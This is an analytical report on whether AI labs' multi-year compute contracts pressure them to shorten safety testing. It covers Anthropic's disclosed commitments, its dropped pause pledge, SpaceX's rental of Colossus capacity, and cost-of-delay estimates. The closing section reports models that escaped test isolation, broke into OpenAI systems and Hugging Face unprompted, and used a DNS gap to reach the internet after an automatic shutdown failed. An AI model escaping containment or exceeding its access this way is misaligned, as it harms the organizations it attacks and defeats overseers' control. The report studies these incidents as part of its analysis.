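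They count slightly against the idea that Altman was hurrying to meet a number he had announced, because a smaller public number should then have eased the pressure. But the relief may have been too brief to matter, since within five months OpenAI was showing a possible supplier a forecast of $856 billion.

OpenAI's later purchases don't suggest a loss of confidence either. It signed the TensorWave contract in November 2026, midway through the quarter when its revenue stopped growing. A leader who still expected enormous demand would do that, but so would one who kept buying because he couldn't admit he had bought too much. The second explanation is hard to dismiss for a company with $130 billion on its balance sheet, because Guenzel found that executives escalate their commitments more in firms with ample money.

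A fairer test would need a change in the signed contracts. If construction delays at Oracle led it to let OpenAI take its contracted capacity two years later, for example, researchers could check whether OpenAI then gave its testers more time. They would also need to know what OpenAI owed before the change, which may stay secret until the company publishes a prospectus.

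## Anthropic's binding purchases and its changing safety policy

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has published many of its contract terms. It filed the prospectus that US law requires, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the company's third-quarter results and the first full total of its commitments. The shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19. Anthropic sold them at $83 and they opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

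Anthropic is also a useful case because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly explained how he decides how much compute to buy, and because the company dropped a major safety pledge in February 2026, after its first large contracts and before its much larger ones.

### What Anthropic owes and how it could leave

The first three rows of the table come from the amended filing, as summarized by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The other rows come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware.

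| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and doesn't repair it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits such a breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft commits a breach, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
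| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year equipment leases | Only on a default |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | If Nscale commits a breach or misses its delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | If Lambda commits a breach or misses deadlines; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time |
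| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion, with no fixed sum | From 2027 | If AMD commits a serious breach |

The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay with a true-up. Anthropic wrote in a draft quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If Anthropic used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion. If the suppliers measure the shortfall only at the end of the term, a two-month stop may cost nothing extra.

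Most of these exits protect Anthropic against a supplier that fails to deliver. They don't help if Anthropic wants to stop, because a safety problem in a Claude model isn't a breach by Google. Late construction could give Anthropic a way out, as it may have done for Microsoft in 2025, but Anthropic can't count on delays when planning a pause.

Anthropic's customers are much freer to cut their spending than Anthropic is. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic had committed to at least $265.6 billion of purchases. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow [its]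 customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, though it also expects its growth rate to decline.

That sentence is the strongest evidence in the accounts of the filing for the contract explanation, because it links the compute bill to a need for fast growth, though not to shorter tests. Anthropic could also grow quickly by selling more of its existing models, but delaying a new model would make fast growth harder.

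### Why the totals run from $417 billion to $895 billion

The published totals differ because they cover different contracts and different dates. Adding up the amounts for each supplier explains most of them.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements with compute suppliers that start in 2026 or 2027 |
| $475 billion | Cloud deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, without the Broadcom leases |
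| $518 billion | An earlier draft's amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of chip capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| $782–807 billion | All the deals named in the October filing, including maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases signed by November 2, without deals that have no fixed sum |

UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives the lowest total, citing a Fortune report, and dates the agreements to the end of 2025. That date is probably wrong, since Anthropic's minimum purchases were only about $55 billion at that time. The $807 billion total is a New York Times tally that Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

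The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under deals without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* identifies these deals as the later purchases of Google's chips and the AMD agreement. If both go ahead in full, Anthropic will spend more than $1 trillion.

The often-quoted claim that Anthropic can't get out of 80% of its commitments comes from the September draft. In that draft, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom accounted for $413.7 billion, or 80% of the $518 billion total. The same four now account for $437.4 billion, or 49% of a larger total. Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts are also hard to leave, bring the share to 58%. The SpaceX deal accounts for up to another 13%, and the table of suppliers doesn't cover the contracts that make up the remaining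 $252 billion or so, so the binding share could be well above 58%.

The payments are also spread over many years. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The other half is due between 2031 and 2045. Spread evenly, the payments come to $5.8 billion a month in the first year and then about $9.7 billion a month until the end of 2030. These monthly amounts matter more than the total for a decision made in 2026.

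### How much compute a believer should buy

Amodei has long predicted very capable AI within a few years, but in February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that buying too much compute too early could bankrupt Anthropic. His caution suggests that believing AGI is imminent is not enough to make a leader buy all the compute he can.

Amodei's argument starts from the delay between ordering compute and using it, which is 12 to 18 months for most of Anthropic's capacity. He gave an example in which revenue grows tenfold each year and reaches $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. If he bought compute for that outcome and revenue came to $800 billion instead, he said, nothing could save the company. The company would also be ruined if he were right about the growth but a year off on the timing.

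The danger is greater for a leader who expects faster growth. If his forecast is a year early, he will collect a third of the revenue he planned for if he expected it to triple each year, and a tenth if he expected tenfold growth. A leader can therefore be nearly certain that AGI is coming and still buy cautiously, because he may not know in which quarter customers will start paying for it.

Buying too little compute is also expensive, but a company can survive it. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, so it rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this was a main reason for the company's operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

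This complicates the belief explanation, because Amodei's expectations about AGI may explain why he wanted a lot of compute, but not how much he committed to buy. That amount depended on a narrower forecast of demand from paying customers, and on how large a forecasting error Anthropic could afford.

### What changed before the deals of spring 2026

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June. It signed a hosting deal with Google in March and the $110 billion contract with Amazon in April. Amodei had explained his caution only weeks before. A change in his beliefs, in revenue or in supply could account for the jump.

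His beliefs about AGI are the least likely cause. He already expected AGI soon when he explained why he held back, and he gave no sign that spring of expecting it years sooner than before.

Revenue changed far more, rising from about $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 slightly exceeded the $4.6 billion Anthropic took in during all of 2025. From the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue grew by a factor of about 5.6 and minimum purchases by a factor of about 4.8. The new contracts can't have caused this revenue growth, since most of their capacity had yet to arrive.

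By Amodei's reasoning, that growth made larger contracts safer. The $69.8 billion due in the first year is about equal to a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and far less than the trillion-dollar annual bill in his example.

Supply and finance mattered too. Anthropic was short of compute, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in May that new funding would help it serve "historic demand", according to an announcement by GIC (2026), one of the investors. The suppliers also offered credit. Mint reported that Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in three steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones.

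Broadcom went further and agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes toward the rent on Anthropic's chips. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the 9% interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic therefore pays less now but more later. If it issued all the notes at once and repaid them after five years, it would owe nearly $65 billion.

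So revenue was probably the main change, and credit allowed Anthropic to act on it. Anthropic's contracts grew almost fivefold while its chief executive's view of AGI apparently stayed much the same, which helps separate the two explanations. If large contracts alone caused haste, Anthropic should have become noticeably hastier from the spring on, but its pace hardly changed by the earlier count of flagship releases.

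The comparison has a weakness because revenue grew alongside the contracts, so the bill didn't become much harder to pay. Minimum purchases were about 12 times annual revenue at the end of 2025 and about 9 times at the end of September 2026. If haste depends on obligations relative to income, we would expect little change. Including the leases and everything else in the $895.4 billion raises the September ratio to about 26, but most of those payments are years away.

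### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs before it trains or releases more dangerous models. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

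Anthropic replaced a firm stopping rule with two kinds of document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports assess the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. Outsiders may learn more from these than they could before, but neither obliges Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments hadn't followed with rules, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone.

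The order of events is as follows.

| Date | Contracts and money | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | Anthropic revises its policy and drops its original promise about defining ASL-4 |
| October 2025 | It agrees to use up to a million Google chips, at a cost of perhaps $35 billion | |
| November 2025 | It signs its contract with Microsoft | |
| End of 2025 | Minimum purchases reach about $55 billion | |
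| February 12, 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion | |
| February 24 | | It drops the pledge to pause |
| March and April | It signs the Google hosting deal and the Amazon contract | |
| June 30 | Minimum purchases reach $265.6 billion | |
| September | Minimum purchases reach $313.8 billion | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down |
| November 2 | It discloses commitments of $895.4 billion | It warns that it may soon cross a threshold in its policy |
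| November 19 | Its shares begin trading | Amodei promises to take as long as safety requires |

The estimate for the October 2025 deal comes from *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate* (Chivers, 2025). Information on the February funding round comes from GIC (2026), which led the round.

Taken alone, these dates are consistent with the contract explanation. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it had already committed to purchases worth about 12 times its 2025 revenue, and it was weeks away from committing to far more. It was probably negotiating with Google and Amazon by then. A promise to stop training for an unknown length of time is awkward for a company about to take on bills it must pay even while training is stopped. Investors who had just put in $30 billion may also have disliked the promise.

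The new rule is better explained by rivalry than by the compute bill. Anthropic made a pause depend on its lead over competitors, but it owes the same amount for compute whether it leads or trails. If the bill had been the main concern, a natural solution would have been to limit the length of a pause, or to promise to pause training while using the machines to serve customers.

A company that dropped a safety pledge because it needed money would have little reason to say so publicly, so Anthropic's stated reasons can't establish whether its contracts drove the change. But the form of the rule, the similar retreats at Google DeepMind and Meta, and the promise Anthropic loosened in October 2024 suggest that contracts were at most a supporting motive.

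### What a two-month delay would cost

The filing's figures and the formula for the extra cost of delay give a rough estimate of how much pressure the contracts could create. The monthly payment, M, is $69.8 billion divided by 12, or $5.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue of about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter.

The other three inputs are assumptions. Suppose a safety problem delays a model by two months, leaves 20% of Anthropic's compute idle, and Anthropic recovers 75% of the cost of that idle compute through other uses. Then

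extra cost of delay = $5.8 billion × 0.20 × (1 − 0.75) × 2 ≈ $0.6 billion

Anthropic takes in that much in about three days. The next table varies the assumptions. Its last three rows describe a halt to all training and research, which used about 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, together with the company's internal use of Claude.

| Compute idle | Length | Cost recovered | Extra cost |
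|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One week | 75% | $0.07 billion |
| 20% | Two months | 90% | $0.2 billion |
| 20% | Two months | 75% | $0.6 billion |
| 20% | Two months | None | $2.3 billion |
| 66% | Two months | 75% | $1.9 billion |
| 66% | Six months | 50% | $11.5 billion |
| 66% | Six months | None | $23 billion |

The most important assumption is how much of the idle capacity's cost Anthropic could recover, and in 2026 even 75% was probably too low for a short delay. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (quoted in Tom's Hardware), so machines that stop training can often serve customers instead. They could also replace the compute it rented at short notice, which cost about $1.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Idling 20% of its committed capacity would free machines worth about $1.2 billion a month. If short-term compute costs twice as much per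 machine, they could replace all of it. Once the short rentals ended, Anthropic would save more than the idle capacity cost, and its long contracts would add nothing to the cost of the delay.

In a long halt, however, Anthropic could move only so much capacity to customers before it met their demand, and it would struggle to resell the rest if other labs were halting too. The bottom rows therefore describe the situation in which contracts could affect a safety decision. Even there, $23 billion is less than a fifth of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September.

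Lost sales would probably hurt Anthropic more than idle machines. Its revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, or about 14% a month. If a delay held revenue at the third-quarter average for two months, the company would lose about $2.4 billion in sales, four times the extra cost in the first example. A lab without long contracts would lose those sales too, so it would have nearly as much reason to hurry.

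### When default would begin to matter

Anthropic has enough cash that idle machines would be a small worry, but missing a payment would be a disaster. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost the same as the $131.7 billion it held in June. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that it raised a record amount in November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's share of that at about $79.4 billion, with the rest going to shareholders who sold. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The September cash, Anthropic's share of the IPO and the private sale add up to about $237 billion.

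How long this would last depends on revenue. The estimates below assume that Anthropic pays for committed compute on the schedule described earlier, keeps spending $1.9 billion a month on everything else, as it did in the third quarter, and neither borrows nor signs new contracts.

| Revenue after September 2026 | Cash runs out |
|---|---|
| Stays at $5.7 billion a month | Autumn 2030 |
| Falls by half | Mid-2029 |
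| Falls to zero | Autumn 2028 |

These dates are rough. The cash would last longer because some of the other costs, such as fees to sales partners, would fall with revenue, and Broadcom's notes would postpone part of the rent. New contracts, which Anthropic signs often, would make the cash run out sooner. Between the draft that Reuters saw in September and the filing of November 2, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, and its maximum commitment to SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

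Lenders and investors would become nervous before Anthropic ran out of money. If they began to worry when it had less than a year of cash left, that would happen in late 2029 with flat revenue and in mid-2028 if revenue halved. Under the first set of assumptions, a two-month delay would bring the date forward by only about three days if revenue stayed flat.

Fear of default therefore can't explain much haste at Anthropic in 2026. It could become a stronger motive after September 2027, when the monthly bill rises by about two-thirds. From then until the end of 2030, Anthropic would need about $11.6 billion of revenue a month to cover its committed compute and other costs, roughly twice its monthly revenue in the third quarter. Two more quarters of 47% growth would be enough. If growth stalled first, the company would have several years to cut costs or renegotiate, but its leaders would have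 a much stronger reason to rush the next model.

### Investors and the next threshold

Investors could put pressure on Anthropic sooner. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo's account of the exhibits to the filing. If releasing a model late made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose access to far more money than the idle machines would cost. Amazon's milestones are less of a concern for safety testing because Anthropic meets them by adding computing capacity, not by releasing models.

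Ordinary shareholders have little power to make Anthropic move faster. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of investors' financial interests, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission and the people its conduct affects alongside profit. Its leaders could accept a costly delay without losing their jobs. They may still care about the share price, which affects their own wealth, their employees' pay and the terms on which the company can raise money.

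On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, adding that the new money strengthened this resolve. If contracts and a shortage of cash had caused the February change, the listing would have been a good time to restore the pledge to pause. His statement resembles that pledge, but it names no test or threshold that would require Anthropic to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz found the prospectus more reserved, and thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

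Anthropic may soon have to decide how to apply the promise. It told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety requirements. If those requirements call for a delay, Anthropic will have to decide what to do with its largest contracts in place and enough cash to pay for a long wait.

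## SpaceX's rental of its AI data centers to Anthropic

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired the Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, when it took over the AI lab xAI in February 2026. xAI used them to train its model, Grok. In May, SpaceX began renting Colossus capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. Most of Anthropic's large contracts bind it for years, but from early 2027 it can end this one on 90 days' notice.

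The deal shows what a competitor would pay for SpaceX's spare compute. If any lab could rent out its spare compute in the same way, its recovery share would be high, and it would have little reason to hurry because of its compute bill.

### How the terms changed

SpaceX first published the terms on May 20, when it filed to sell shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes. The companies then enlarged the deal and delayed the option to end it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' later filings.

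| Filing | Monthly rent at full capacity | Total if the deal runs its course | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 2026 | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | 90 days after notice, at any time |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | $44–46 billion | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May for the other |

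Anthropic is obligated to pay only a small part of the $120.5 billion total. Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease, which would have cost Anthropic at most $7.5 billion. Under the October terms, if Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can, it will pay $13 billion to $19 billion from the start of December 2026 until it leaves, depending on how the rent divides between the two agreements. That is about 10 to 15% of the total.

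SpaceX can also give notice, so Anthropic can't count on keeping the machines. Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". An owner has good reason to want a short lease during a shortage, because the owner can then raise the rent or take the machines back for its own models. The arrangement removes most of Anthropic's risk of paying for idle computers, but Anthropic could lose machines it still needs.

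### What each company gained

Colossus used less than half of its computing capacity in 2025, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. SpaceX told investors that the rental would "monetize unused compute capacity" and that it expected to sign similar contracts, as The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports.

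SpaceX signed its next rental deal within weeks. On June 5, Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month for the use of about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 through June 2029. Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet demand for its business AI service, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. Reflection AI, a lab that develops open models, rented a smaller share for $150 million a month.

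In the third quarter, SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion, mostly from renting out computing capacity (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). It made an operating profit of $431 million, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier (The Business Times, *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*). Part of the improvement came from Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in August.

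Anthropic needed the machines mainly to serve existing customers. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and stopped lowering limits at busy times. Some customers had been moving to OpenAI's competing product because of the limits.

Resale can therefore make it cheaper for one lab to slow down, but the industry as a whole may not slow down. The machines that xAI didn't need went to a stronger competitor. Even if Anthropic uses them only to serve customers, they free other machines for training. A lab that paused for safety reasons and rented out its chips might likewise help a rival pass it.

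### What happened at xAI

The contract explanation predicts that xAI would have been under strong pressure in 2025, because it had enormous fixed costs and unused machines. Yet it left much of Colossus idle, which suggests that paying for computers doesn't automatically make a lab find work for them. xAI may have lacked the staff or software to use them well. We also can't infer from this low use how carefully xAI tested Grok.

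The rental raised the cost to xAI of using its own chips. An owner with spare capacity has a reason to produce more, as Edison did at his lamp factory. But once a tenant will pay for that capacity, the owner gives up rent with each additional training run. Renting out capacity therefore weakens the incentive to start projects just to keep the machines busy.

Musk seems to have reasoned this way. In August 2026 he temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, which relies on the same investigation. He reportedly asked engineers to justify their use of chips, threatened to fire people who wasted them, and cared more about revenue per chip than benchmark scores. SpaceX dropped its AI companions in September. In November it disbanded the 60-person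 team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, though the generator may continue.

These cuts fit the idea that rental income reduces the pressure to launch products, but too much else changed at xAI to conclude that the rent caused them. Several co-founders had left, Musk had said in March that Grok needed to be rebuilt, and he dissolved xAI as a separate company in the month the rental began. Weak products may have caused both the rental and the cuts. In November the president of the AI division told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic, and falling behind could equally have led SpaceX to hurry its remaining models.

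The reported changes at xAI, including dropping a video generator, concern what it worked on and how much it earned from its chips, not safety. A lab can cut products and still rush the ones it keeps. To link the rent to safety, researchers would need to know how long xAI tested each Grok model before and after May 2026, and whether it published the results on time.

SpaceX still had reasons to hurry when renting out its data centers. Google could cancel or pay less if SpaceX hadn't delivered the promised chips by September 30. According to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that it had to balance its customers' needs against training Grok 5. Its AI business spent $16.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. Some of the pressure may have moved from releasing models to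 building data centers, where missing a deadline has different risks.

The deal also complicates the belief explanation. A leader who thought that very capable AI was close, and that his own lab could build it first, would probably not rent his chips to a competitor. Musk may have been less confident in Grok than in the arrival of AGI. The short notice period also let him take the machines back within months if he changed his mind.

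### What idle compute is worth in a shortage

The investment newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, estimated that of SpaceX's first tenants, Anthropic's original rent was about $5 per chip-hour and Google's was about $11.50. Anthropic's share included many older chips, which probably explains much of the gap. CoreWeave was listing a comparable newer chip at about $10.50 an hour.

Anthropic's rent is roughly $25 billion a year per gigawatt, and each gigawatt costs about $29 billion to build. At that rate SpaceX would recover its construction costs in 14 months, not counting electricity and staff. SpaceX's finance chief said in October that new installations were paying for themselves in less than a year at current prices, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. He has an interest in sounding confident, but the higher rent Google pays makes his claim plausible.

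Rental prices appear to have risen in 2026. Oracle claimed that customers were renewing old chips at 20% above the original price, and Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, a broker's note, forecast further increases. A reader of the robonomics analysis objected that specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave were earning less than $10 billion a year per gigawatt. The reader suggested that these companies had locked in lower prices in earlier contracts, which would explain the gap and also mean that prices had since risen.

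For a lab that rents its compute, the relevant comparison is between what it pays and what a new tenant would pay, over the time the machines would otherwise stand idle. If p is the new rent as a share of the lab's own payment, T the length of the halt in months, and L the months before the new tenant pays in full, then

recovery share from resale = p × (T − L) / T

Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June, so a handover of one or two months seems realistic once the two sides have agreed. If a lab halts for six months and rents out its compute after two months at 90% of the price it pays, it recovers 60% of its compute costs for the halt. If it rents the compute out after one month at 120%, it recovers all of them. A plausible range for a six-month halt in the 2026 shortage is therefore about 60 to 100%, assuming that the lab starts looking for a tenant early and is willing to help a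 competitor. Colossus had spare capacity throughout 2025, but Anthropic's rental began only in May 2026.

Renting out capacity is much less useful during a short delay. Few tenants would move their work onto new machines for two months, and even the "short-term" lease to Anthropic was meant to last at least 180 days. A lab that stops briefly has to use the capacity for its own customers and other research.

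SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a reason to make replacing Anthropic sound easy, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic and so didn't have to file the contracts. Its agreement with Google four days later supports its claim about redeployment, at least for that summer.

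Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was also looking at ways to sell computing capacity to other businesses. But OpenAI and Anthropic would find this harder than SpaceX, which owns its machines. A lab that rents from a cloud company may need permission to sublet, and the cloud company may not want the lab competing with it for customers.

In a shortage, the supplier could take the capacity back and rent it out at the higher price, which would relieve the lab of its commitment just as subletting would. A ban on subletting wouldn't normally stop a lab from using the machines to sell more access to its existing models. Limits on subletting therefore matter most when both the supplier and the lab are short of customers.

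### One lab slowing and all labs slowing

SpaceX could find tenants because other AI developers wanted more compute than they had. Anthropic alone accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). If all the developers stopped training at once, they would all have spare machines and few would need to rent any.

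Paying customers would absorb part of the surplus. About 34% of Anthropic's compute served customers in the first half of 2026. If every lab had the same split and moved all its compute to serving customers, the capacity for serving them would nearly triple. At the 47% quarterly growth Anthropic reported for the third quarter, demand would take about eight months to catch up. It would probably take longer without new models to attract customers, and labs would have to cut prices in the meantime. A general slump would be worse, because customers would also be using less.

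The table applies the formula for the extra cost of delay to Anthropic's bill of about $5.8 billion a month, with 66% of its compute idle. The recovery shares are assumptions.

| Situation | Cost recovered | Two-month halt | Six-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic halts alone and quickly finds other uses | 90% | $0.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Anthropic halts alone and finds them slowly | 70% | $2.3 billion | $6.9 billion |
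| All labs halt training, but customers keep buying | 40% | $4.6 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Demand falls everywhere | 10% | $6.9 billion | $20.7 billion |

The same contracts cost nine times as much in the worst case as in the best. We can therefore infer little from evidence that labs could easily rent out spare compute in 2026 about how they would behave in a slump, or whether they would accept a joint pause. A lab that pauses together with its competitors is also less likely to lose customers to them, an advantage the table does not include.

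The supply of compute is also growing fast. Musk expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts running by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 gigawatts in September 2026. He said in November that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, though the two companies have announced no such contract, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. If SpaceX rents this new capacity to tenants who can leave on 90 days' notice, a fall in demand could put a lot of compute back on the market within a few months.

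Anthropic's right to end its SpaceX rental would reduce the cost of halting even then. Suppose demand collapses in spring 2027, after both non-cancellable periods have ended, and Anthropic halts for six months, giving SpaceX notice on the first day. If Anthropic's monthly bill includes the full SpaceX rent, the bill would fall by $3.1 billion after three months. The extra cost in the table's last row would then fall from $20.7 billion to about $12.3 billion.

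SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion in rent over the same six months. It would have to look for new tenants in a falling market, and every machine it offered would lower the price other labs could get for theirs.

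## The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken into other organizations' computers during testing. Over the next three months, both labs paused some of their training, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release. Both still had to pay for their compute throughout. If compute commitments make labs hurry, we would expect both to have resisted the pauses or cut them short.

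### The incidents behind the stops

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced, the models got past the controls that isolated them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

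OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside tester's setup left the models connected to the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic describes both cases in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

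OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In early August it found that Astra, its next flagship, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay the release.

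### What stopped and what carried on

Most of the stops involved reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each task, together with the software it runs in, is called an RL environment.

| What the lab stopped | For how long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Customer products and some research |
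| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI: RL training and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | About a month | Sales and other work |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Other RL training |

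OpenAI described the summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Right after the incident, it stopped using frontier models on its research machines in any way that let the models run code or reach the internet. It restored a safer way to run code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case what else could resume. Even after the two weeks, much of the work on Astra had to wait for more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research to those systems first.

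The September pause was broader: OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause followed an incident on September 20, when an OpenAI research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post and its search tool failed. The model found a gap in the DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed, so the model ran for another two and a half hours.

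OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped (Diario TI, *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, 2026). Abandoning the model is the opposite of escalating a commitment, although OpenAI had probably spent far less on one research model than it owes for a data center.

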